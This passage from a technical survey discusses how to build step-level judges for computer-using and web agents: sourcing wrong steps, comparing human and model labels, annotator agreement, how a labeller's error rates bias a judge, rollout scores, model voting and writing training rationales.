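| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% | 3 more tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% | 2 fewer tasks |

Their explanation is that the rule helps a judge that can reliably recognise how one error leads to others. That fits the arithmetic of false alarms, but their other measurements give it little support. On GAIA trajectories, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the first error 48.0% of the time, and the thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, found it 49.2% of the time. If the rule hurts one and helps the other, the reason must be something this measure doesn't capture.

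Chance may also explain part of the pattern. Differences of two or three tasks out of 53 mean very little. The seven-task difference is stronger evidence. If the rule had no real effect and changed the results of only those seven tasks, all seven would change in the same direction 1.6% of the time. If it changed eleven results, nine for the better and two for the worse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 6.5% of the time. A developer should try the rule with the judge they intend to use.

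### Where the steps come from

An agent's own attempts contain the kind of mistakes its judge must catch, but the mix of mistakes depends on the agent. Fan and colleagues ran five models on each of 200 tasks. The weakest, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early on difficult tasks, before it could make more errors. Steps collected from that model alone would include few errors from late in a task.

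Expert demonstrations are plentiful and cover more apps and websites. Running an agent on their stored screens, as Chen and colleagues did with AndroidControl, adds real agent mistakes to the data, but none caused by an earlier mistake.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the failures of 12 agents on desktop tasks with the errors in three training datasets. The errors in the datasets were mostly low-level slips that were visible at once, such as invalid clicks. The agents more often planned badly or misjudged what they had already done, and some of these failures became recognisable only several steps later. Training a judge mainly on misplaced clicks gives it few examples of actions that look sensible on the screen but belong to the wrong plan.

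Labeled wrong steps are scarce because demonstrations contain almost no errors and the many errors in agents' attempts are unlabeled. Someone has to find those errors, or the developer has to create wrong steps.

### OS-Oracle's constructed errors

Wu and colleagues created wrong steps by taking demonstrations from seven public datasets and altering correct steps to imitate four failures they had seen in agents.

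| Error type | How they constructed it | Example in the alarm task |
|---|---|---|
| Operation failure | Type before clicking the text field, repeat a click that already worked, or keep scrolling at the end of a page | Tap "new alarm" again although the new alarm is open |
| Inefficient recovery from an error | Insert an unexpected screen and count every action except "back" as wrong | Pick an hour although the timer has opened instead |
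| Mistimed termination | End an unfinished task, or continue a finished one | Stop before confirming the alarm |
| Inaccurate localization | Keep the type of action but move it to another element | Tap 10 instead of 11 |

To produce an unexpected screen, they searched for other trajectories that contained a very similar screen, chose one at random and used the screen that came next, which was real but belonged to the wrong task.

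To create misplaced clicks, they used OmniParser, a program that finds buttons and other interactive elements on a screen. Where a dataset included the phone's own description of its screen, they kept a detected element only if it closely matched one in that description, with the area shared by the two outlines making up more than 70% of the total area they covered. They then divided the screen into quarters and took at most one element from each. This spreads varied errors across the screen, but many will be far from the correct button and easy to reject. Some of the chosen elements may also be correct, since a magnifying-glass icon and a search field, for example, may both open the search.

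Phone tasks make up 58% of the finished dataset. GPT-4o's check of the labels offered limited protection against acceptable actions being labeled wrong, because Wu and colleagues had told it which error each action was supposed to contain. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that adds plausible errors to stored successful trajectories.

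### Web-Shepherd's rejected actions and checklists

Kim and colleagues collected their own demonstrations. After three hours of training, each annotator took three or four websites, invented 20 tasks for each site and carried them out. Reviewers discarded 15% of the results, which left 851 tasks on 50 websites, with 9,473 expert actions.

For each expert action, several models, including GPT-4o-mini and a small model trained on the demonstrations, proposed alternatives for the same page. Kim and colleagues kept up to five that differed from the expert's choice, for a total of 30,960 rejected actions. Pairing each rejected action with its expert action gives about 31,000 preference pairs. Kim and colleagues report 40,000 pairs, which matches the number of expert and rejected actions combined.

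An action that differs from the expert's can still be right. Typing "Sony Camera" straight into a search box achieves the same as clicking on the box first. Kim and colleagues therefore wrote filtering rules that depend on what the expert did:

- If the expert scrolled, opened an address or sent the user a message, an action of any other type counts as wrong. GPT-4o checks the content of messages.
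- If the expert dragged something, the alternative counts as wrong unless it is a drag, a scroll or a hover.
- If the expert clicked on an element, a click on a different element counts as wrong unless it has an equivalent meaning.
- If both actions click on or type into the same element and only the order differs, the alternative is not a wrong example.
- In other cases, an alternative counts as wrong if its type differs or it would not lead to an equivalent result.

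The rule for scrolling is the most doubtful. If an expert scrolls to find a product and the agent searches for it by name, the rule labels the search an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't guarantee correct labels. They also found that the rejected actions included more clicks and fewer scrolls than the expert actions, so a judge could gain some accuracy just by favouring scrolls.

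GPT-4o wrote the checklists. It received the task, the expert's trajectory and a reason for each action, which Qwen-2.5-VL-72B had added afterwards. It first analysed the task, then listed subgoals, usually three to five. Kim and colleagues wanted broad items, such as "filtering" instead of one item for each filter, so that the order of the expert's clicks would matter less. Because 851 checklists were too few for training, they had GPT-4o write more for 1,000 existing tasks from another dataset and for newly generated tasks. That brought the total to about 3,600, so roughly three quarters of the checklists are not based on a demonstration from this project. The trained judge also writes checklists, and one of its common errors was listing subgoals that the website couldn't support, such as using a filter that didn't exist.

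Peng and colleagues checked 100 rejected actions from the training data of WebArbiter, another judge for web agents whose developers also sampled alternatives from models, and found that 30 were valid. Many of the other comparisons were too easy. Only 24% of WebArbiter's pairs contained two actions of the same type that both targeted something actually on the page. In the rest, a judge could often find the worse action without understanding the task, for example because that action named an element that didn't exist.

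Peng and colleagues instead constructed alternatives that were easy to confuse with the right action, such as the wrong date in a booking calendar or the 1984 film *Dune* instead of the 2021 one. They had a strong model compare each pair five times and dropped the pair only if all five comparisons contradicted the label. This removed 179 of 10,000 pairs. They audited the remaining data and found that 12 of 100 rejected actions were valid, so the filter had missed most of the bad labels.

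### Whether constructed errors resemble real ones

Wu and colleagues compared constructed errors with errors that GPT-4o had picked out. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 50,000 right steps. One copy also got 50,000 steps that GPT-4o had identified as wrong, and the other got 50,000 constructed errors. The test consisted of 738 actions that an agent had really proposed and people had labelled, half of them right. The last two columns below follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that Wu and colleagues report. (F1 combines the share of right actions that a judge accepts with the share of accepted actions that are right.)

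| Judge | Accuracy | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 58.3% | 82% | 65% |
| Trained with GPT-4o's negatives | 55.4% | 92% | 81% |
| Trained with constructed negatives | 60.0% | 91% | 70% |

The judge trained on constructed errors got 34 more test items right than the judge trained on GPT-4o's negatives. Wu and colleagues blame noise in GPT-4o's labels, which is plausible, since GPT-4o judged only 62% of the same test items correctly. But the judge trained on constructed errors beat the untrained model by 13 items, which is within the margin of error, and it accepted more wrong actions than the untrained model did. Training on the full dataset raised accuracy to 63.1%. The comparison is a good reason to distrust GPT-4o's negatives, but Wu and colleagues didn't test constructed errors against real errors labelled by people.

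The January 2026 critic paper *GAIA* argues for using real errors. It ran two versions of the agent UI-TARS on stored phone screens and compared each action with an expert's. A click was right if it landed within 14% of the screen distance from the expert's click, and a swipe had to go in the same direction. The first round of data contained about 134,000 right and 137,000 wrong actions, all from agents and none labelled by hand. In a sample of 300 wrong actions, 64% were clicks.

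*GAIA*'s errors come from real agents, but its labels can mark a valid action as wrong because it differs from the expert's, a weakness that Web-Shepherd's rules try to reduce. In one of *GAIA*'s own examples, tapping the on-screen Back icon counted as an error because the expert had used the phone's Back button. The paper's evidence against training on constructed errors is also indirect. Its judge, choosing among eight actions, raised an agent's step success on AndroidControl by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for UI-Genie-RM, a judge trained partly on constructed errors, but the two judges differ in other ways too. The test also used reference actions to decide what was right, which favours a judge that has learned to predict the expert's choice, even where another action would work as well.

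Peng and colleagues ran a more controlled test and got the opposite result. They trained six models on each of two sets of about 10,000 pairs, one from WebArbiter and one constructed from the same demonstrations. With the constructed pairs, all six were better on average at choosing between actions on unfamiliar websites, by 1.8 to 6.5 points. How the researchers chose the errors made a large difference. The smallest model scored 75.5% when the errors were drawn from the current page alone, barely above the 74.2% it scored with WebArbiter's pairs. It scored 80.7% when the choice of errors also took account of how experts moved through the site.

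The two results are compatible if label quality and difficulty matter more than whether an agent or a program produced the error. Bu and colleagues give a reason to include agents' own errors anyway, though they trained agents rather than judges. Of their 100,000 training examples, 10,000 showed how to notice and correct a mistake. Replacing human mistakes with agents' mistakes in those 10,000 raised success on desktop tasks from 16.1% to 18.8% and recognition of existing errors from 17.2% to 26.6%.

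A developer with a limited labelling budget can run the agent on stored screens, accept the actions that match the expert's and have people score only those that differ. This costs much less than scoring every action and corrects most of the cases where automatic matching would mark a valid action as wrong. It still misses mistakes that build on earlier ones, so part of the budget has to go to labelling complete attempts.

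## Choosing between people and models to give the scores

People are slower and more expensive labellers than models, so a developer needs to know how much more accurate human scores are and how much they improve the trained judge and the agent. To measure this, Chen and colleagues collected scores from GPT-4o with a basic prompt, from GPT-4o with an improved prompt, and from people. They then trained a judge on each set of scores and had each judge choose among three candidate actions on AndroidWorld.

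| Source of scores | Scores correct | Judge's accuracy | Agent's success rate | Tasks out of 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | 32.8% | 38 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% | 39 |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% | 40 |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% | 42 |

The order is the same in every column, but the evidence gets weaker from left to right. The first column comes from experts' audit of 100 random samples. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy are 78% to 91% for GPT-4o with the basic prompt, 85% to 96% with the improved prompt, and 93% to 99% for people. People were clearly more accurate than GPT-4o with the basic prompt. With the improved prompt, GPT-4o made eight errors and people made two. If the experts checked the same 100 steps for both, a difference at least this large would occur by chance between 3% and 11% of the time, depending on how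 many errors the two shared.

Chen and colleagues tested the judges on held-out steps, but they don't report how many there were or who labelled them. If the same in-house team labelled them, the judge trained on that team's scores would have an advantage over the other two, because it had also learned the team's conventions for borderline steps.

The last gap, between 40 tasks and 42, is far smaller than the sampling error on 116 tasks. It is also no larger than the unexplained difference between this result for human scores and the 44 tasks in the main experiment. The comparison is good evidence that people labelled more accurately than GPT-4o with a basic prompt, but almost none about how much their accuracy helps an agent.

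GPT-4o may also have seen the correct action when it gave its scores. The appendix on annotation refers readers to a printed prompt for "GPT-based scoring", which includes the expected correct action and instructions to treat it as background information and to be tolerant about coordinates. The prompt's title says it is for generating rationales, so Chen and colleagues may have removed the correct action when they wanted scores. If they didn't, 92% is GPT-4o's accuracy when it is given the correct action, and it would probably do worse on new attempts that have no expert action for reference.

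### Models that cannot see the answer

OS-Critic Bench, from Wu and colleagues, contains 738 test actions. Each comes with the task, the history and the screen, but no reference action. Half of the actions are correct, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns below are again calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted |
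|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 78% | 54% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 66.9% | 67% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.6% | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 67% | 31% |
| OS-Oracle-7B (trained judge) | 68.0% | 86% | 50% |

GPT-4o's score is 30 points below the 92% it reached in the other study. The datasets differ, so the reference action may not explain the whole gap. Wu and colleagues don't report how often their experts agreed, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

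GPT-5 and the small trained judge differ by only one in the number of actions they judged correctly, but they made very different mistakes. GPT-5 caught 254 of the 369 wrong actions, compared with 186 for the trained judge, which accepted far more of the right ones. When Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check an agent's actions before execution, the agent's success rate tended to fall.

On AgentProcessBench, the collection of tool-using trajectories that Fan and colleagues labelled with three values, models come closer to matching people's labels. The best of 20 models, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in thinking mode, matched 81.6% of the human step labels. Also in thinking mode, Kimi-K2.5 matched 75.9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 72.8% and GPT-5.2 71.0%. Based on the reported trajectory lengths and shares of correct steps, a judge that approved every step would match about 63%, which is more than the 54.4% that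 LLaMA-3.3-70B matched.

Finding the first error is harder. A model gets credit for a trajectory only if it puts the first error at the same step as the human labels, or correctly finds none. Gemini did this in 65.8% of trajectories. On the longest quarter of trajectories, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model, and step accuracy fell by 4 to 13. Gemini and the strongest open model both gave the positive label too often, the open model more so. GPT-4o can be much worse at this kind of task. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that in one test on attempts by teams of agents, GPT-4o named the responsible agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9%.

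Newer models still judge steps in on-screen tasks less accurately than people do. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on CUAStepBench, which has 5,634 human-labelled steps, about 500 of them wrong. The best set-up, which combined DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini-3.0-Flash, found 43% of the wrong steps, and just under half of the steps it flagged were actually wrong. Wan and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by keeping attempts whose outcome was unclear from the screenshots. A human expert who judged whole attempts also disagreed with the reference verdicts fairly often, with an F1 score of 82.2, compared with 77.9 for GPT-5.5.

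*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) split the judgement of a step into four questions. People answered them for hundreds of desktop attempts, producing 67,264 labels. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement.

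| Question about the step | Human score | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it serve? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 0.987 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 0.847 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 0.869 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.940 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good as people at recognising what a step was for and when a subgoal was complete. It was much worse at judging progress, which is closest to what a right-or-wrong score records. It also too often judged subgoals feasible, calling them infeasible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. Without reasoning, it called them infeasible in 9.7% of cases, so reasoning moved it further from the human rate.

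Results on other agents fit this division. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 labelled only the type of action in each step, and its kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.758 to 0.984. For phone tasks, *iOSWorld* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 to 0.61 between people and a judge that assesses each step. They disagreed mainly because the judge was more lenient. A model can therefore do the descriptive labelling fairly safely, such as recording which subgoal a step serves, while people decide whether the step helped.

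Not all models are lenient, however. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the first mistake in attempts to fix software bugs, and included ten successful attempts among the failures. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of the ten. A successful attempt can contain a real mistake, but a human annotator marked one in only one of the same ten. When the attempts came from a weaker coding agent, both models marked a mistake in all ten successful ones. Their predecessor, GPT-5.5, did so in four of the first ten and three of the second. A developer who replaces an old labelling model with a new one may therefore find that the labels, once too lenient, are now too harsh.

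### How far people agree with one another

Human labels need the same scrutiny. The 89.1% agreement between Fan and colleagues' two experts corresponds to a kappa of 0.767. Kappa is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two published figures imply a $p_e$ of about 53%, which is high because most steps are correct. The experts therefore achieved about three quarters of the agreement that chance left open.

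Fan and colleagues showed the annotators official solutions, along with labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and told them to verify each step themselves. People tend to drift towards suggestions they see, which psychologists call anchoring. To test for this, Fan and colleagues had different annotators relabel 100 random trajectories without the models' suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues compare this with the 89.1% and conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without adding much bias.

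That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The 89.1% is the agreement between two individuals, while the 84.1% is the agreement between new labels and the original ones, which two experts had presumably already corrected by discussion. Corrected labels should be easier to match than one person's labels because they contain fewer mistakes. As a rough model, suppose that labels have two values and each annotator independently mislabels a share $e$ of steps. Two annotators then agree on $(1-e)^2 + e^2$ of the steps. An agreement of 89.1% implies that $e$ is about 6%, so an equally careful new annotator should match the corrected labels about 94% of the time. The observed 84.1% is about ten points below that, rather than the five points that the original comparison suggests.

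Anchoring is one possible explanation. The new annotators may also have made more mistakes without help, as Fan and colleagues believe, or used a different threshold between neutral and wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The models' own scores are better evidence against strong anchoring. If the experts had mostly copied the suggestions, the models that supplied them should score highest on the finished benchmark. But with thinking turned off, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched 70.1% and 71.4% of the final labels, while Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, whose labels the experts never saw, matched 78.3%. The suggestions may still have swayed the experts to a lesser degree on difficult steps. Fan and colleagues could test this without new labels by checking whether the original labels on those 100 trajectories match the models' suggestions more often than the new labels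 do.

The 84.1% for an unaided group of qualified people is only 2.5 points above the best model's 81.6%, so on these text-based tasks the model came almost as close to the final labels as the group did. A single annotator may not be much better than a good model. People have a clear advantage when they work in an organised process with training, two independent opinions and a way to settle differences.

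Wang and colleagues barred annotators from using language models, so annotators who complied could not have anchored on a model's suggestions. A reviewer labelled each trajectory independently before seeing the annotator's version, because reviewers had found it hard to give thorough feedback on such long tasks. The resulting kappas are higher than Fan and colleagues', even for progress. But it is unclear whether the annotators' labels in that comparison were made before they received the reviewers' feedback. If they weren't, the feedback explains some of the agreement.

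A moderate number of careful labels can improve a judge substantially. Fan and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 800 of their trajectories and tested it on the other 200. Its step accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.6%, higher than GPT-5.2's. The benchmark has five attempts at each of its 200 tasks, so unless they kept all attempts at a task together in the split, the model was trained on other attempts at most of the test tasks. A developer who labels one set of tasks and deploys the judge on others should expect a smaller improvement.

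### Why the direction of the errors matters

Two labellers with the same accuracy can produce very different judges. Let $q$ be the probability that a step is right, given everything the judge can see. The labeller fails a right step with probability $a$ and passes a wrong one with probability $b$. The probability that the step receives the label "right" is then

$$\tilde{q} = (1-a)\,q + b\,(1-q) = b + (1-a-b)\,q$$

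With enough data, ordinary training makes the judge's output approach $\tilde{q}$, because the judge only ever sees labels. A developer who approves every step with an output above 50% therefore approves every step for which

$$q > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - b}{1-a-b}$$

provided that $a + b$ is below 1. If the labeller flips both kinds of label at the same rate $e$, and $e$ is below one half, the right-hand side is $(\tfrac{1}{2}-e)/(1-2e)$, which is exactly one half. Random flips make the judge less confident but leave its decision threshold in place. Unequal rates move it.

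| Labeller | Fails right steps | Passes wrong steps | Judge approves steps whose chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Lenient | 5% | 30% | 31% |
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 69% |
| GPT-5's rates on OS-Critic Bench | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| GPT-4o's rates on OS-Critic Bench | 22% | 54% | 0% (approves everything) |

On a balanced set, the lenient labeller is more accurate than the one that flips labels at random (82.5% against 80%), but it teaches the judge to approve some steps that are more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. GPT-5 has low accuracy as a labeller, but its errors on this test are nearly symmetrical, so they barely shift the judge's threshold for approving a step. At GPT-4o's error rates, even a step that is certainly wrong gets the label "right" more than half the time, so the judge would learn to approve every step.

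A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can restore the 50% threshold by approving a step only when the judge's output exceeds $(1-a+b)/2$, which is 62.5% for the lenient labeller.

Best-of-n selection suffers less from a shifted threshold, because $\tilde{q}$ rises with $q$ and the candidates keep their order. But the differences between them are multiplied by $1-a-b$. This leaves 65% of the difference between a right and a wrong step with the lenient labeller's error rates, and 24% with GPT-4o's. With smaller differences, the judge needs more data to learn the ranking, and other noise can change the ranking more easily.

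The derivation assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same for every kind of step, but real labellers make more mistakes on some kinds than on others. If a model always approves taps on greyed-out buttons, then $b$ is 1 for those taps, and no threshold or amount of data will teach the judge to reject them.

Chen and colleagues' results hint at such patterns in GPT-4o's scores. The judge trained on human scores reached 94.9% accuracy, so the model could learn the task well. If the errors in 14% of GPT-4o's scores had been random, training on many thousands of steps should have averaged most of them out. But the judge trained on those scores reached 86.3%, almost exactly the accuracy of the scores, which suggests that it learned the errors too. This inference depends on a test set of unknown origin, but it is consistent with the lean towards approval in other tests.

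The share of wrong steps also affects how reliable a model's "wrong" labels are. Suppose that 9% of steps are wrong, as in CUAStepBench, and the lenient labeller scores every step. It would correctly reject 6.3% of all steps and wrongly reject 4.6%, so 42% of its "wrong" labels would fall on right steps. A developer who needs examples of wrong steps from a capable agent's runs should have people check the rejected steps first, because they are few and many are mislabelled.

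How much of this noise a developer can accept depends on how the scores are used. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which trains computer-using agents with a judge's scores, argues that reinforcement learning tolerates a judge's mistakes better than best-of-n selection does. Training combines rewards from many screens and actions, while in best-of-n selection a single wrong preference can decide what the agent does next. This argument applies only to errors that cancel out. If the judge consistently misses one kind of mistake, training will keep rewarding the agent for making it.

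Wan and colleagues show that imperfect scores can be good enough for training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter judge almost entirely on labels from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.0-Flash, and used about 20 human-labelled trajectories to tune the criteria. The judge found only 33% of the wrong steps in CUAStepBench, but agents trained on its rewards had a success rate on the test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher, averaged over six set-ups, than agents trained on the benchmark's own rule-based success checks. The reward combined a score for the whole attempt with the average of the step scores, so errors on single steps had little influence. The same judge would be poor at catching a single harmful step, such as an accidental deletion.

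### Scores from rollouts

To find out what "first mistake" labels capture, Shen and colleagues used rollouts, which measure how often an agent succeeds when it continues from a given point. Their agent, which ran on Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses each project's own tests to check whether a fix works. For 47 failed attempts, they restarted the agent from many points and estimated its probability of success at each.

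The labels and the rollouts disagreed most of the time. Four OpenAI models marked 95 distinct steps as first mistakes, but the estimated probability of success did not fall at 64 of them. It also did not fall at five of the ten steps that Shen and colleagues measured from the human annotator's labels. The largest fall usually came early, often at an unremarkable step where the agent read a file and settled on a wrong diagnosis. The models tended to mark a later step, where the agent stated the diagnosis in full or acted on it.

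When the two methods disagree, neither is simply wrong. A bad edit can be a real mistake even if it doesn't change this agent's chances of success because the agent nearly always notices and reverses it. A reasonable search can lower those chances if the results happen to mislead the agent. Rollouts measure how a step changes one agent's chances, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to abandon an attempt. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the point their measurements recommended would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting wherever a model had marked a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points. A judge that has to explain to a user why a step was wrong needs scores for whether the step itself was a mistake. So does a judge that must prevent side effects, because an agent that emails the wrong person and then completes the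 task still gets a perfect rollout score.

Estimating success rates precisely takes many continuations. With eight, the number used in *Math-Shepherd*, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of 18 percentage points. A developer needs 28 continuations on each side of a step for a fall from 50% to 25% to equal two standard errors. Shen and colleagues concentrated continuations where the estimates changed most and still ran about 331 per trajectory. In simulations based on their measurements, this procedure found the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time, because many failures consist of several small falls.

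The environment also introduces errors. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 74% of the attempts they tried to replay, because some programs print different values on each run. In addition, 31% of continuations failed because they ran out of steps, which makes late steps look worse than they were. Rollouts are therefore most useful for checking whether the steps a labeller rejects really hurt the agent, using a small sample of labels in software that a developer can reset exactly.

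### Several models, with people for the disputes

Asking more than one model is a cheaper way to improve model scores. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test set of 984 pairs of actions for tool-using agents, with one right and one wrong action in each pair. GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku independently judged whether the supposedly right action was strictly better. Li and colleagues kept the pairs that all three models confirmed and dropped those that all three rejected. People checked some of the pairs with mixed votes.

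In a random sample of 100 pairs that had passed the models' check, people agreed with the result 96% of the time (95% interval: 90% to 98%). This is encouraging for a set made with so little human labour, but it doesn't cover the good pairs that the models threw out. Keeping only unanimous cases also favours steps that current models already find easy. Choosing the better of two actions may also be easier than scoring one alone.

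To see what voting can achieve, suppose three models each have the same error rates as the lenient labeller in the earlier table, passing 30% of wrong steps and failing 5% of right ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for approving a step | Fails right steps | Passes wrong steps | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model approves | 5% | 30% | 31% |
| At least two of three approve | 0.7% | 22% | 37% |
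| All three approve | 14% | 2.7% | 57% |

A majority vote does little to reduce leniency, because two lenient models still outvote a strict one. Requiring unanimous approval removes most of the wrong steps that would otherwise be approved, but it also rejects one in seven correct steps.

People can recover those right steps if the developer sends them every step on which the models disagree. Under the same assumptions, they would review 39% of the steps in a balanced collection, or 19% in one where 9% of steps are wrong. Wan and colleagues used a similar check on whole trajectories. GPT-5.5 and a rule-based checker gave opposite verdicts on 71 of about 1,000 trajectories. People reviewed those 71, about 7% of the collection, without knowing which verdict came from the model, and they sided with the model more often.

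Comparing the models' labels is less useful when the models make the same mistakes. If all three passed exactly the same wrong steps, there would be no disagreements to review and 30% of wrong steps would still get through. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean either that the labels are good or that the models are wrong in the same places. Adding a related model helps especially little, since related models can agree very often. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 attempts that Shen and colleagues showed them, compared with 21 of 57 for the most similar pair among the less closely related models.

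Part of the human budget therefore has to go to scoring a random sample of the steps on which the models agree. If people find no errors in 100 such steps, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. The same sample can be used to estimate the rates $a$ and $b$ for correcting the judge's threshold, if it includes enough wrong steps. With 100 wrong steps, an estimate of 30% for $b$ has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the judge's real threshold could be anywhere from 20% to 39%. With 400, the range narrows to 26–35%.

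## Generating rationales and training the judge on them

A judge that only outputs a number can be trained on the scores alone. A generative judge also needs written rationales to imitate, and human scores usually come without them. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to press a button for each step, without explaining their choice. A strong model therefore has to write the rationales afterwards. Their value depends on what information the model has when it writes them, and on what the developer does when the model's assessment differs from the human score.

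### Three ways to produce a rationale

Chen and colleagues' prompt gives GPT-4o the instruction, the screenshot, the earlier actions, the agent's stated thought, its proposed action and the reference action. It lists grounds for approving a step, such as dismissing a pop-up that blocks the task, and grounds for rejecting one, such as going in a loop. A mismatch between thought and action also counts against a step, and the prompt gives the example of an agent that states it will switch on Wi-Fi but taps the Bluetooth switch. GPT-4o may use the reference action as background, but it must never mention it and must write as if it hadn't been given one. The ban makes sense because the judge won't be given a reference action in use, and rationales that cited one would train it to refer to something missing from its input.

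The prompt fits only part of the dataset. AndroidControl supplies an expert action for each screen, but AndroidWorld has none for the screens an agent reaches, and Chen and colleagues don't explain what they gave GPT-4o for those 26,000 steps. They also don't say whether it saw the human score. GPT-4o had to give its own verdict, 1 or 0, and a reason. In their audit, GPT-4o's scores were wrong 8% of the time even with the better prompt, while human scores were wrong 2% of the time. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, the two disagreed on 6% to 10% of the steps, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Unless the researchers removed or rewrote the rationales for those steps, they trained the judge on them to argue for one verdict and then give the other.

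Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o more help by telling it the type and cause of each error they had constructed, so it only had to connect the error to the screen and the task. In the alarm example, they would tell GPT-4o that the tap had landed on the wrong element, and it would write that the agent picked 10 although the user wanted 11.

She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, gave no such hints. They trained a judge for mathematical solutions on human labels from PRM800K, and had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, assess each labelled step four times. The model had to examine the earlier steps, then the current step's purpose, the source of its data, its consistency and its calculation, before answering yes or no. They kept about 289,000 analyses whose answer matched the human label.

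| | Extra information for the writing model | When its verdict conflicts with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The reference action | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | The type and cause of the error | Discard the example |
| She and colleagues | None | Discard the analysis, then reuse it as a bad example |

### An argument for the verdict

A rationale made in any of these ways justifies the annotator's verdict but doesn't record how the annotator reached it. Suppose an annotator rejects a scroll through the alarm list because the "new alarm" button is already visible. GPT-4o may justify the same rejection by writing that the list has no more entries. Both reasons fit the score, but if the button is visible and the list does have more entries, only the annotator's reason still justifies rejecting the scroll.

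Chen and colleagues' rationales may not reflect GPT-4o's own reasoning. The sample answers in their prompt put the result before the reason. Because a language model generates text in order, GPT-4o wrote its verdict before any explanation. The judge they trained, by contrast, has to write the reason first. Asking GPT-4o for its analysis first, as She and colleagues do with their model, requires nothing extra and gives the analysis a chance to influence the verdict.

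Although the prompt bans the words "ground truth", GPT-4o can still base its rationales on the reference action. If that action opens the "Network" menu, GPT-4o may write confidently that the setting is in there, although nothing on the screen shows it. Training on this rationale teaches the judge a useful fact if most phones keep the setting there, but otherwise teaches it to make such claims without evidence. Rationales can also rely on earlier steps that the judge doesn't see. Another of the prompt's examples rejects a tap that confirms a deletion, because the agent had earlier selected John Appleseed instead of John Smith. If the pop-up doesn't show the name, a judge that receives only the current screen has no evidence of this mistake, and training on the rationale teaches it to make up earlier steps. A developer should therefore give the model that writes the rationales the same history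 as the judge, and check a sample of rationales for claims that the judge's input doesn't support.

The thoughts that accompany the actions in Kim and colleagues' data pose a related risk. The experts recorded no thoughts, so Qwen-2.5-VL-72B wrote one for each expert action after seeing the screen that the action led to. The rejected actions came from other, mostly smaller models, presumably with those models' own thoughts. A judge could then score well by recognising which model wrote the thought. In the test set, a model also added thoughts to the expert actions afterwards, so a high score there can't rule this out. However, the judge improved a live agent whose candidate actions all came from one model, so it must have learned more than the differences in style between models.

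People can write rationales too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a judge trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons with written reasons. The researchers broke each human rationale into a checklist of points and rewarded the judge for reasoning that agreed with them. This gave better results than rewarding correct verdicts alone. But human explanations are slow to collect, and Kim and colleagues had a model write the explanations for their test set because they found it hard to guarantee the quality of human ones. A faster way to check a model's rationales is to ask annotators for a few words on a small sample of steps and count how often the model gives the same reason.

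### What discarding conflicts removes

Cleaning the data by throwing out every example in which the model disagrees with the score also makes the data easier, because models disagree most often on difficult steps. Suppose 1,000 steps include 800 easy ones, on which the model agrees with people 95% of the time, and 200 hard ones, on which it agrees 60% of the time. The filter keeps 760 easy steps and 120 hard ones, so the share of hard steps falls from 20% to about 14%.

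| | Before | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy steps | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Hard steps | 200 | 120 | 80 |
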